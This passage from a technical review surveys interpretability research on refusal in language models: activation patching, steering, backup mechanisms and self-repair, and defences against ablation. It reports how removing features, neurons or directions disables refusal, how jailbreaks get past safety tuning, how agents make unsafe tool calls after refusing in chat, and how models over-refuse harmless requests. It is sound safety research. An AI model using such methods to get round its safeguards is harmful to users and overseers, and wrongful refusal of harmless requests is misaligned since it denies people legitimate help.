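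Even a well-controlled patch creates a hybrid model that nobody trained. In *Represented but misread* (2026), patching activations from a fine-tuned model into its base model moved the base model's score on one measure to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored only −0.04. That effect is larger than the whole difference between the two models, so the patch can't simply have transferred the fine-tuned model's behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is corrupted could also change the conclusion.

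A patch may also fail because it covers too few token positions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, gave Qwen2.5-7B two-option questions and told it either to answer or to withhold the answer. Copying the activations at one token position from an answering run into a refusing run always made the model give the correct answer. The reverse patch produced no refusals at one position, but at three positions it turned 84% of the outputs into refusals.

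As a control, Liu and colleagues told the model to give the wrong option instead of refusing. Single-position patches then worked in both directions, so not every instruction that overrides an answer causes the difficulty. In the refusal experiment, the model was following an instruction to withhold an answer, which may not work like a learned refusal of harmful requests, though they report a similar asymmetry on harmful prompts. A researcher who patched only one position might wrongly conclude that the donor's activations couldn't produce refusal.

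### Side effects on nearby prompts

Over-refusal is most likely on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a general benchmark may contain few of these. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test around such requests in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 harmful prompts that open models had answered, 50 for each of eight models. For each prompt, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours, five that kept the request's structure and five that reused its alarming words.

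The methods tested are steering methods, which add a refusal vector to the model's own activations. They don't copy activations from a donor, despite the benchmark's name. The experiment still tests sufficiency, because it adds the vector to a model that had complied. The table gives the results for Gemma-3-4B, converted to refusal rates. The harmful column includes the original prompts.

| Steering method | Harmful refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Selective gain |
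|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 1.2% | |
| AST, applied to every prompt | 87.1% | 71.6% | −1.5 |
| CAST, applied when activations match a pattern | 58.5% | 23.2% | 18.3 |
| AlphaSteer, constrained to spare ordinary prompts | 65.8% | 5.2% | 43.6 |
| AdaSteer, scaled by a harmfulness signal | 87.6% | 13.3% | 57.3 |

AST raised refusals of harmless neighbours as much as refusals of harmful prompts, so on this test it behaved like component B. Testing only harmful prompts would not reveal this, because AST and AdaSteer look equally good on them.

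Capability scores can miss wrongful refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points while raising refusals of harmless neighbours from 2.9% to 29.2%. The neighbours are deliberately close to harmful requests, so these rates overstate how often users would meet a wrongful refusal, but they are a good measure of whether the added vector separates the two kinds of request.

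### Editing a selected part of the weights

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether training a small, selected set of weights is enough to strengthen refusal (*C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*). They attached refusing and complying openings to harmful prompts and estimated which MLP output channels contributed most to the difference in the model's next-token predictions. The selected channels covered less than 5% of the model's parameters.

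They then trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, changing only those channels. One copy learned to refuse and the other to comply. The edit adds the difference between them to the original weights:

```
edited = original + α · (refusing copy − complying copy)
```

They chose the strength α separately for each model and category of harm, to get the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping over-refusal within a cap. One unusually good control used the same number of channels from the bottom of the ranking, with the same data and strength. Another control trained all the MLP output weights. The table shows their results averaged over five categories.

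| Refusals, harmful / harmless | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 25.8% / 1.2% | 22.6% / 0.4% |
| Top-ranked channels | 65.0% / 5.6% | 69.0% / 5.6% |
| Bottom-ranked channels | 44.7% / 1.3% | 65.4% / 8.2% |
| All MLP output weights | 65.0% / 8.3% | 65.9% / 5.2% |

The edit passes the sufficiency test on both models, since refusals of harmful prompts rose by about 40 points or more and over-refusal rose by only about 5. Kasliwal and colleagues credit this result to their choice of channels. On Llama, editing the bottom-ranked channels instead produced about half of the increase in refusals of harmful prompts, so the choice mattered, although this also caused almost no over-refusal. On Gemma, the bottom-ranked channels produced 92% of the increase. Selecting channels rather than training all the MLP output weights reduced over-refusal by about 3 points on Llama and slightly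 increased it on Gemma.

These differences come from a single training seed. The comparison also favours the top-ranked channels, because the researchers tuned α for them and reused that value for the bottom-ranked ones. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026), a related study by some of the same researchers, notes that researchers rarely test directly whether such rankings find causally important neurons.

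Kasliwal and colleagues trained new refusal behaviour into the selected channels instead of transplanting it from a safety-tuned donor. The recipients were instruction-tuned models that already refused about a quarter of the harmful prompts. The results are good evidence that training those channels can produce refusals, but much weaker evidence that the original refusals came from the same channels. The researchers could test that by switching the channels off in the unedited model.

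## When removal shows nothing: backup mechanisms

Switching a component off can leave the refusal rate unchanged even if the component was producing refusals, because another part of the system may produce them instead. A developer who concludes from this that the component is useless may remove one of only two working safeguards.

### Two causes of the same refusal

Suppose a chat model's safety tuning and a guard model would each be enough to stop a particular harmful request.

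| Safety tuning | Guard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | Refused |
| Off | On | Refused |
| On | Off | Refused |
| Off | Off | Answered |

Removing either component changes nothing, but removing both changes everything. Philosophers call an outcome with more than one sufficient cause overdetermined.

Most removal tests rely on a definition of cause that doesn't work in this case. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the definition to the philosopher David Lewis. It says that an event depends on a cause if the event would happen with the cause and wouldn't happen without it. In the table, the refusal would still happen if either the guard or the safety tuning were removed alone, so by this definition it depends on neither. Mueller argues that interpretability experiments based on this definition systematically miss causes of this kind.

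When the tuning and the guard back each other up, removing both loses far more refusals over many prompts than removing either one. Suppose that, of 100 harmful requests, both components would stop 80, only the tuning would stop 6, only the guard would stop 4, and neither would stop 10. Removing the guard loses 4 refusals, removing the tuning loses 6, and removing both loses 90.

A backup can be active all the time or start only after something else fails. A guard that screens prompts is always active, since it flags a harmful request whether or not the model would have refused it. In self-repair, the backup's activity changes because of the damage. A researcher can find an always-active backup by inspecting the intact system, but a backup that starts only after damage may not be detectable there.

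### The hydra effect

Interpretability researchers first noticed self-repair in tasks unrelated to safety. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family completes factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect and total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with the output it produces on other prompts.

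They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers after it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally pull the score down pulled less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They illustrated it with a toy model in which a component normally supplies the value *u*:

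```
output = component + backup
backup = 0   while the component supplies u
backup = u   once the component is gone
```

The output is *u* either way, so removing the component has no total effect, although in the intact network it supplied everything.

Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found similar "backup heads" and suggested that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

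Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text:

```
self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found that self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and that it varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

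Some of this repair happens without any backup. Before predicting a word, the model rescales its activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually makes them smaller, so rescaling amplifies the rest. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. They also found that setting a head's output to zero can disturb the rescaling more than replacing it with the head's output on another prompt, so a surprising null result is worth repeating with a different method of removal.

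Neither study measured refusals, but partial repair of a score could preserve every refusal and so hide a component's contribution. Suppose the score for starting a refusal is 5 points higher than the score for starting a helpful answer, and one component supplies 6 of those points. Without repair, removing the component leaves the refusal 1 point behind, and the model complies. If the rest of the network restores 70% of the 6 lost points, the refusal is 3.2 points ahead, and the model still refuses.

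### Refusal features that stay dormant

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) found signs of self-repair in refusal itself (*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*). They studied Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

For each harmful prompt, the researchers collected the features closest to the refusal direction, adding more until switching them off made the model comply. They then dropped blocks of features that hardly affected the probability of an answer starting with "I", as refusals often do, and kept only the features that survived this pruning under three random seeds. This left 110 features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma across all prompts. Switching them off produced harmful answers to 70% of 861 harmful prompts on Llama and 33% on Gemma. Switching off the same number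 of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful answers on Llama and five harmful answers on Gemma.

Many of the selected features, 77 on Llama and 1,656 on Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had picked them. Although switching off an inactive feature should do nothing, harmful answers fell from about 603 to 372 on Llama and from about 284 to 103 on Gemma when Prakash and colleagues left these features out of the removal. Most likely, the inactive features switched on once the active ones were gone and restored some of the refusals. A test that removed one feature at a time would probably have found that the inactive features had no effect.

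The dormant features may push a damaged model towards refusing anything, rather than act as a second detector of harm. On Llama, 74% of those examined became active on special formatting tokens, nearly always on the marker that opens every text. A token in these models can't receive information from later tokens, so activity at the opening marker must be a response to the removal, not to the harmful request. When the researchers forced such features to high values on harmless requests, Gemma called meditation harmful, then illegal, and refused to discuss it. Llama didn't refuse, though it sometimes repeated the word "no".

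The follow-up analysis also kept only prompts on which removing the dormant features alone had an effect. Removing truly inactive features couldn't have had an effect, so some of the dormant features may have been inactive on the prompt but active while the model wrote its answer.

To look for interactions, Prakash and colleagues trained a factorization machine to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones. It gives each feature *x* a weight, as a linear probe does, and adds a term for every pair:

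```
score = constant + Σ wᵢ xᵢ + Σ (vᵢ · vⱼ) xᵢ xⱼ
```

The researchers used the vectors *v* to find more features resembling those already selected. On Llama, removing only the new features produced harmful answers to 330 of the 372 prompts mentioned above. Removing features chosen with a linear probe did so for only 101 prompts from the whole set. The researchers conclude that refusal features interact non-linearly, but they also ranked the two groups differently, the new features by similarity to features already known to matter and the probe's features by weight. The pair terms also describe which features occur together in harmful prompts, not the effect of removing them together.

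The 330 successes are evidence against redundancy between the new features and the earlier ones, because if removing either group is enough to stop a refusal, neither can compensate for the loss of the other. Removing the new features switched off 12% of the active earlier features on average and reduced activation in the rest by 81%, so the two groups look more like successive steps in one mechanism.

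### Redundancy across layers

The layers of a network can also look redundant when they aren't. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer, which is already a joint removal. Suppose a researcher instead gives each of 32 layers its own refusal direction and removes all of them except the one at layer 12, where the direction has the strongest effect. If this loses as many refusals as removing all 32, then keeping layer 12's direction made no difference, but that doesn't show that refusal is redundant.

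But the result shows only that layer 12 couldn't preserve the refusals on its own. Even that conclusion is weak, because the removals at layers 13 and above may also erase what layer 12 had added. Evidence of redundancy would have to include refusals that survive the removal of any one layer but disappear when several layers are removed together. The low overlap between Yu and colleagues' refusal circuits also suggests that redundancy is possible, but doesn't establish it.

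### Defences with a trained backup

Some developers now train backups deliberately. In *Moving the Safety Barrier*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe DRAA (dynamic routing adaptive alignment), a defence against attackers who can alter a model's internals. They find MLP neurons that are unusually active on unsafe prompts and switch them off, then collect prompts that the intact model refuses and the damaged model answers. They use preference training on these pairs of responses to teach the model to favour the refusal. The original neurons' weights stay fixed during this training, so other weights have to learn the behaviour.

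The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on 313 harmful prompts. The researchers selected the neurons to remove afresh in each trained model.

| Training | Harmful answers, intact | Harmful answers, selected neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 14 | 279 |
| Ordinary safety preference training | 0 | 245 |
| SafeNeuron, an earlier neuron-level defence | 0 | 183 |
| DRAA | 0 | 26 |

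The three trained models are indistinguishable when intact. Keeping the original neurons fixed also seems to matter. In a separate comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks that removed the selected neurons succeeded 21.1% of the time after preference training without this restriction, and 3.5% of the time with DRAA.

By the definition used so far, whether the backup is load-bearing depends on the conditions a developer claims. On these prompts, the intact DRAA model does no better than the one with ordinary safety training, so the backup adds nothing measurable. With the selected neurons removed, DRAA prevents most of the harmful answers that ordinary training allows, so the backup is load-bearing against that attack. The selected neurons account for only 26 of 313 prompts in the DRAA model. For a system like this, calling the *set* of routes load-bearing makes more sense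 than calling any one of them load-bearing.

The neuron search examines intact models, though, so it could easily miss a backup that starts only after damage. Li and colleagues tested for such backups more directly in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, using harmful instructions embedded in pictures. They removed one fixed set of neurons from both the base model and the DRAA model, then also removed neurons whose activity had jumped after the first removal. The table combines these results with the intact models' scores from the main comparison.

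| Harmful answers out of 313 | Base model | DRAA |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 158 | 0 |
| Fixed set removed | 209 | 81 |
| Fixed set and jump neurons removed | 253 | 169 |

Removing the jump neurons added 88 harmful answers in the DRAA model and 44 in the base model. DRAA's advantage over the base model fell from 128 prompts to 84, so these neurons account for about a third of it. To show that the jump neurons are a backup, the researchers would also need to remove them from the intact model, where removing a pure backup should change nothing. Removing the same number of random neurons would help rule out general damage.

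The trained backup doesn't always work. In the intact LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older image-reading model, DRAA reduced harmful answers on the same task from 267 to 42, but removing the selected neurons raised the count to 187. Against an attack that chose its targets by a different method, Qwen2.5-7B gave 291 harmful answers with DRAA and 299 without it.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar defence that adds backups one at a time. Each round of training removes every refusal direction found so far and teaches the model to refuse without them. To discourage blanket refusal, the training also keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts when no directions are removed.

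### Refusals carried by written reasoning

In reasoning models, the written chain of thought provides a second way to produce refusals, outside the activations. The model uses this text as input when it writes the answer, so reasons for refusing in the text can still lead to a refusal after an intervention changes the activations.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured the two carriers separately in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests that the unaltered model refused, and steered the activations away from refusal, changed the reasoning text, or did both.

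| Activations | Reasoning text | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Original | 0% |
| Steered | Original | 39% |
| Unaltered | Written under steering | 48% |
| Steered | Written under steering | 94% |
| Steered | None | 70% |

Changing both the activations and the reasoning removed almost all the refusals. A researcher who steered the activations but kept the original reasoning would conclude that activations carry about two-fifths of them. The model answered at most 87 requests across the two single changes, so at least 7 of the 94 needed both. If every request answered after one change was also answered after both, as many as 46 could have needed both. Those are the only requests for which either the original activations or the original reasoning was enough to preserve the refusal by itself.

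Under activation steering, deleting the original reasoning raised compliance from 39% to 70%, so the reasoning text had been sustaining some refusals. To separate this effect from that of steering, the researchers would also need the compliance rate without reasoning or steering.

Both changes push the model towards compliance rather than only removing a carrier. The steering results also varied by layer, and 39% is the best of them. The guard model used to detect refusals agreed with human labels on 86% of a 50-answer sample. Scoring errors at that rate should not erase the large differences in the table, but they may change the minimum of 7.

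Written reasoning doesn't always support refusal. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal from the activations of several reasoning models, including the one Yang and colleagues studied. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short made refusals more common. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues used only requests the model refused, while Yin and colleagues were investigating why models comply.

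Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads that suppress the refusal signal. Switching off about 3% of heads brought attack success below 10%, compared with over 30% on plain harmful requests for two of the models. A removal test can also show nothing when a later part of the network cancels a component's contribution. Removing the component then won't change the answer, even though the component had detected the harm. Yin and colleagues list self-repair as one of the limits of their removal experiments.

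### Testing for a backup

With two components, a researcher needs four refusal rates: with both components on, with each on alone, and with neither. These give an interaction term:

```
interaction = R(both) − R(A alone) − R(B alone) + R(neither)
```

For the earlier example with safety tuning and a guard, the interaction is 90 − 86 − 84 + 0 = −80, the negative of the 80-request overlap. A negative interaction means that the components back each other up, and a positive one means that they depend on each other. For the reasoning model, treating steering and rewritten reasoning as removals gives 100 − 52 − 61 + 6 = −7. A value near zero can mean that the components act separately, or that they overlap on some prompts and depend on each other on others. Comparing outcomes prompt by prompt can help distinguish these cases.

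The number of tests grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components have 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations of on and off. With 100 prompts per combination, testing them all takes 102,400 answers, not counting checks for over-refusal. Prakash and colleagues' 110 Llama features have 5,995 pairs and about 10³³ combinations.

Sequential removal needs far fewer tests. The researcher tests every component, removes the one with the largest effect, then tests the rest again and repeats. For ten components, this takes at most 55 tests, and it can detect backups that start only after damage. It can still miss a pair if neither member has an effect alone, so it helps to begin by removing all the candidates together. If most refusals survive, the system has another source of refusals. If they disappear, the researcher can restore components one at a time to see which bring them back. Larger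 removals also do more general damage, so each should be compared with a random removal of the same total size.

Internal measurements can help a researcher choose what to remove next. If a component has a large direct effect but a small total effect, something downstream is probably compensating. But a researcher can't establish that refusals depend on a component by linking effects in a chain. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him and survives because he ducked. His survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because he would also have survived if it had never moved. Similarly, an adapter may strengthen a model's refusal direction, and the model may need that direction to refuse, but the model may refuse just as many requests with the adapter unloaded if the direction was already strong enough without it.

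If removing one component changes no refusals, that result is still useful to a developer who wants to switch off only that component. If none of 100 representative requests changes from refused to answered, the true share of refusals lost is probably below about 3% under the conditions tested. Null results for two components don't justify switching off both, because each was tested with the other still in place.

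## Whether the component responds to harm or to something that accompanies it

Removing a component can show that refusals depend on it, but not which property of a prompt makes it act. Suppose every harmful prompt in a developer's data begins with "How do I" and every harmless one begins with "Write". A guard that blocked all prompts beginning with "How do I" would score perfectly on this data, and switching it off would eliminate every refusal. But it would also block "How do I bake bread?" and allow harmful requests that began with "Write".

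In machine learning, a shortcut feature is a property that accompanies harm in the data and that a component can learn more easily than harm itself. Vocabulary, topic and sentence structure can all be shortcuts, as can the chat template, which is the fixed text and special markers that a developer wraps around each message. Pythia 12B refused far more often when the prompt opened with a description of an assistant, so it was evidently responding to more than the request.

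### Changing the harm or the wording

A researcher can test whether a component responds to harm by changing one property of a prompt and keeping the rest as close as possible to the original.

| Change to a harmful prompt | Example | A component that tracks harm | A component that tracks a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the harm, keep the wording | "How to kill a neighbour" becomes "How to kill a weed" | Stops acting | Often keeps acting |
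| Keep the harm, change the wording | A paraphrase or a translation | Keeps acting | Often stops acting |
| Keep the request, change the format | The same text in another chat template | Keeps acting | May stop acting |

No rewrite of a prompt changes only its harmfulness. Replacing "neighbour" with "weed", for example, also changes the vocabulary. A good test therefore uses many pairs of prompts, built in different ways, and includes both harmful and harmless rewrites to catch defences that block everything or nothing.

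In Karne's experiment, which changed the wording of requests but kept their intent, Gemma-4-31B-IT's refusals depended heavily on how bluntly a request stated its aim.

### Probes that learned the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe learned to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. On held-out prompts from the same two sets, accuracy was above 98%.

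The probes missed most harmful prompts from other sources, recognising 0% to 31% of HarmBench prompts and 0% to 43% of AdvBench prompts. One possible reason is that some of the harmful training prompts were questions, whereas AdvBench consists of commands, like much of the harmless training data.

To test for shortcuts, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length, and then paraphrase the result. The table gives the probes' accuracy for AdvBench, with Alpaca as the harmless training set.

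| Model | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Harmless rewrites, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe flagged about 79% of the harmless rewrites. It had flagged nearly all the harmful originals, so removing the harm lowered its flag rate by only about 20 points. Paraphrasing removed most of the false alarms, which suggests that the probe was reacting to the phrasing. A probe that tracks harm should also keep flagging the harmful originals after the same kind of paraphrasing.

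Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on the original sets, and usually above 95%. A test on those sets therefore could not have exposed a probe that relied on vocabulary, though this doesn't prove that the probes did.

### Baselines a probe has to beat

A successful probe is weak evidence that safety training taught a model to recognise harm, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that the training worked. The probe is a simple classifier that separates harmful from harmless prompts using the model's activations, and it can succeed for several other reasons.

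A probe can separate two groups of prompts simply because it was trained on too few examples. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* describes probes trained on 24 prompts about sensitive topics in Chinese politics and 24 matched controls. They separated the two groups perfectly in nine models, at every layer tested. The same method also perfectly separated prompts about food from prompts about technology. In Qwen3-8B, it even separated the 48 political and control prompts after their labels were randomly shuffled.

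A straight line can split three points on a page in any way, provided they don't lie on one line. A flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions can almost always do the same for 48 points, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that the models represent political sensitivity. On prompts left out of training, accuracy fell to about 50% with the shuffled labels but stayed between 73% and 100% with the real ones. When the study left out a whole political topic at a time, accuracy at the best layer in each of eight models was still between 94% and 100%. The models therefore seem to represent political sensitivity as a general category.

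Testing on held-out prompts doesn't rule out shortcuts, because those prompts usually share the style of the training set. The probe should also beat a classifier that only counts words, preferably on matched pairs where word counts are little help.

The same probing method also has to work better on the safety-tuned model than on the base model. If it works equally well on both, pre-training was enough to produce the distinction. This is a real possibility, since Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already activate the refusal direction in base models. Even a probe that beats all these baselines shows only that the information is present, and finding out whether refusals depend on it requires intervening on the model.

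### Over-refusal tests as evidence of selectivity

Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a component responds to alarming words rather than harm, by using those words in safe questions. XSTest includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. OR-Bench does the same on a larger scale, with prompts generated by language models. Wang and colleagues' probes classified ordinary prompts almost perfectly but wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions, so a check on ordinary prompts alone could easily have missed the fault.

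The change in XSTest refusals can also help show what safety tuning has taught a model. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, supervised tuning raised Llama's over-refusal by more than it cut attack success, so Llama may have learned to react to alarming words. The Gemma model they trained with written reasoning became much harder to attack with almost no rise in over-refusal, which is good evidence that its refusals aren't triggered by alarming words alone.

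A low XSTest score is weaker evidence that a component responds to harm if the developer trained on the benchmark's questions, as Zou and colleagues did for circuit breakers. XSTest also mainly tests for responses to vocabulary, so a component that responds to sentence structure or the chat template could pass it.

### How safety tuning separates inputs

Safety tuning a model's own weights can also teach it shortcuts. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in small models trained on an artificial language, which let them decide exactly what made an input unsafe. Each input combined a task with text for the task to act on, as "design" can combine with "bomb" or "bicycle", and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe. They applied supervised tuning, preference tuning and unlearning, which also trains the model away from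 the harmful answer.

For each input, they measured how close its activations lay to the average for safe and for unsafe inputs:

```
score = distance to the unsafe average − distance to the safe average
```

The score should be positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones. Safety tuning separated the two groups, especially in the deeper layers, and stronger tuning methods separated them further. Llama-2 7B Chat and Llama-3 8B Chat showed similar clusters on a set of 500 safe and unsafe instructions. These chat models were compared with their pre-trained versions, so some of their separation could come from learning to chat rather than from safety tuning.

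To find what caused the clusters, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety tuning from the weights after it. The difference, Δ*W*, acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones. They then added it to the original weights in varying amounts:

```
new weights = weights before safety tuning + α · ΔW
```

Setting α to 0 removes the safety tuning, and setting it to 1 restores it. Raising α separated the clusters further, and values above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks while preserving its performance on safe inputs. This is stronger evidence than the clusters alone because the researchers changed the weights and measured the effect.

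They also built jailbreaks in the artificial language. One kind used task symbols that weren't in the safety data but had the same function as symbols that were, like a request in a language the data didn't cover. The model had learned what the new symbols did, but these jailbreaks could still get past the safety tuning because refusal had become tied partly to the symbols themselves. Other jailbreaks mixed a safe task with an unsafe one. Against one preference-tuned model, success rates ranged from 31.5% to 97.2%, depending on the kind of jailbreak.

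Successful jailbreaks produced activations closer to those for safe inputs than ordinary unsafe inputs did, and the learned change, Δ*W*, barely affected these activations. This is partly to be expected, because Jain and colleagues kept only the jailbreaks that the model had answered. But stronger kinds of jailbreak also produced activations closer to those for safe inputs than weaker kinds did, which supports the researchers' explanation that jailbreaks work by failing to trigger the learned change.

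### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model may still represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak stops it from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that chat models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal mainly at the chat-template tokens that follow it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal without fully reversing the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reports a similar structure across five model families.

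These results are compatible with those of Jain and colleagues, because a jailbreak can resemble a safe prompt in the activations that control refusal while other activations still indicate harm. A developer who measures only the activations that indicate harm could therefore conclude that a defence is working on prompts that the model answers.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* calls the step between recognition and behaviour "routing". The distinction matters because a model can recognise sensitive content without refusing to answer. In GLM-Z1-9B, a probe identified political sensitivity perfectly on held-out topics, but the model answered all 32 sensitive questions in English and refused 3 of 16 in Chinese.

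The study also tried to remove the direction for political sensitivity in four models. In three of them, human raters found 15 of 32 answers accurate before the intervention and 17 afterwards, while evasions fell from 6 to 4. These models censored little on those prompts to begin with, so the counts are weak evidence that removing the direction restored accurate answers.

In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, refusals disappeared, but only 1% of the resulting answers were accurate and 39% named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. The study concludes that the direction carries knowledge of the topic as well as the policy of refusing. But the intervention did more than remove the component along that direction. It subtracted the component between 2 and 20 times over, and a multiplier of 8, which eliminated refusals, leaves it reversed and seven times its original size. This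 distortion may have caused some of the confusion between events, although the same procedure with a safety direction produced no wrong events.

Sample size affects such comparisons too. With 8 pairs of prompts, the political and safety directions in the model Yi-1.5-9B appeared closely aligned, with a cosine of 0.83. With 120 pairs, the cosine fell to 0.06.

### Attention heads between recognition and refusal

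In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026), who also wrote the political study, looked for the model components that carry out routing. The full analysis covered three models, with 120 pairs of sensitive and control prompts for each. Frank compared how well a model predicted the control prompt's answer when given each prompt in a pair. He then ran the model on the sensitive prompt, replaced one attention head's activation with the one from the control prompt, and measured how much this reduced the difference. This gave the head's necessity score, and the reverse swap gave its sufficiency score.

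| Model | Best candidate head: necessity / sufficiency | Later heads weakened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% / 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% / 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% / 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Frank calls these candidates "gates" and the later heads that strengthen the signal "amplifiers". The Qwen gate's effect is small, but none of 10,000 randomised versions of the data matched it. But Frank ran the swap test on only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so another head may have a larger effect. Qwen refused just 9 of 120 political prompts, 8 of which were about Tiananmen, so much of its internal evidence may come from prompts it doesn't refuse.

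To test the effect on actual refusals, two people labelled Phi-4-mini's answers to harmful requests, 33 per condition, without knowing which intervention had produced each answer. A third person settled their disagreements.

| Heads targeted in Phi-4-mini | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
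| Ten heads across layers | 8 of 33 |
| An earlier selection of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Refusals clearly depended on the ten heads together, while the effect of the gate alone was too small to detect with 33 answers. The experiment had no comparison with ten randomly chosen heads, so general disruption could account for some of the loss of refusals. In Gemma, an intervention on all the selected groups of heads reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, even though the internal tests had found a gate there. An effect on internal scores evidently doesn't guarantee an effect on refusals.

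Frank also wrote the requests in a simple cipher to test whether routing still works when the format changes. The signal for harmful content fell by 88% in Phi and 70% in Gemma, and the models mostly treated the text as a puzzle to decode. This looks like a failure to recognise harm in an unfamiliar format, though Frank leaves open whether the models understood the requests at all.

When Frank inserted the gate's activation from the plain version of each request into Phi, an automatic check labelled 58 of 120 answers as refusals, compared with none before. No one checked these labels by hand. A similar test on Qwen produced no refusals, but Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 plain versions, so there were few refusals to restore.

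### Refusing in words and acting through tools

An agent can do harm by using tools, for example to transfer money or retrieve a patient's record, regardless of what it writes in its reply. Refusal training that works on text may not affect those tool calls.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. They presented each request as ordinary chat, with tools available, and with tools plus pressure to comply. They used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as those that requested protected data or lacked a required approval. Five open models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. With tools but no added pressure, each model made an unsafe call on between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat.

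Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289 when it had tools. A text benchmark would count all 289 as blocked, roughly twice as many as held up in the tool setting. Command-R-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal, mainly because it seldom used tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

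The researchers then looked for the cause in the models' activations. They estimated one direction by contrasting harmful and harmless chat prompts, and another by making the same contrast in prompts with tools. The two directions were similar in three models, with cosines of 0.74 to 0.80, but much less similar in Command-R (0.39) and Llama-3.1-70B (0.21). The results therefore don't establish a separate direction for unsafe tool calls. In four of the five models, activation along the chat direction was weaker when tools were present, and in all five, weaker activation predicted unsafe calls fairly well.

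Removing the chat direction had different effects in different models. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Harmful chat requests refused, before → after | Harmful tool prompts with an unsafe call, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 78% → 94% | 46.0% → 23.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% → 33% | 32.5% → 35.0% |
| Command-R-7B | 68% → 33% | 12.0% → 18.0% |

Removing the direction made Qwen refuse more, so it can't be a refusal direction of the usual kind in that model. In all three models, when refusals rose or fell, unsafe calls did the opposite, though Mistral's small change in calls could be chance. The direction seems to influence both, mostly by changing whether the model calls a tool at all. After the removal, 64% to 78% of the calls these models still made were unsafe.

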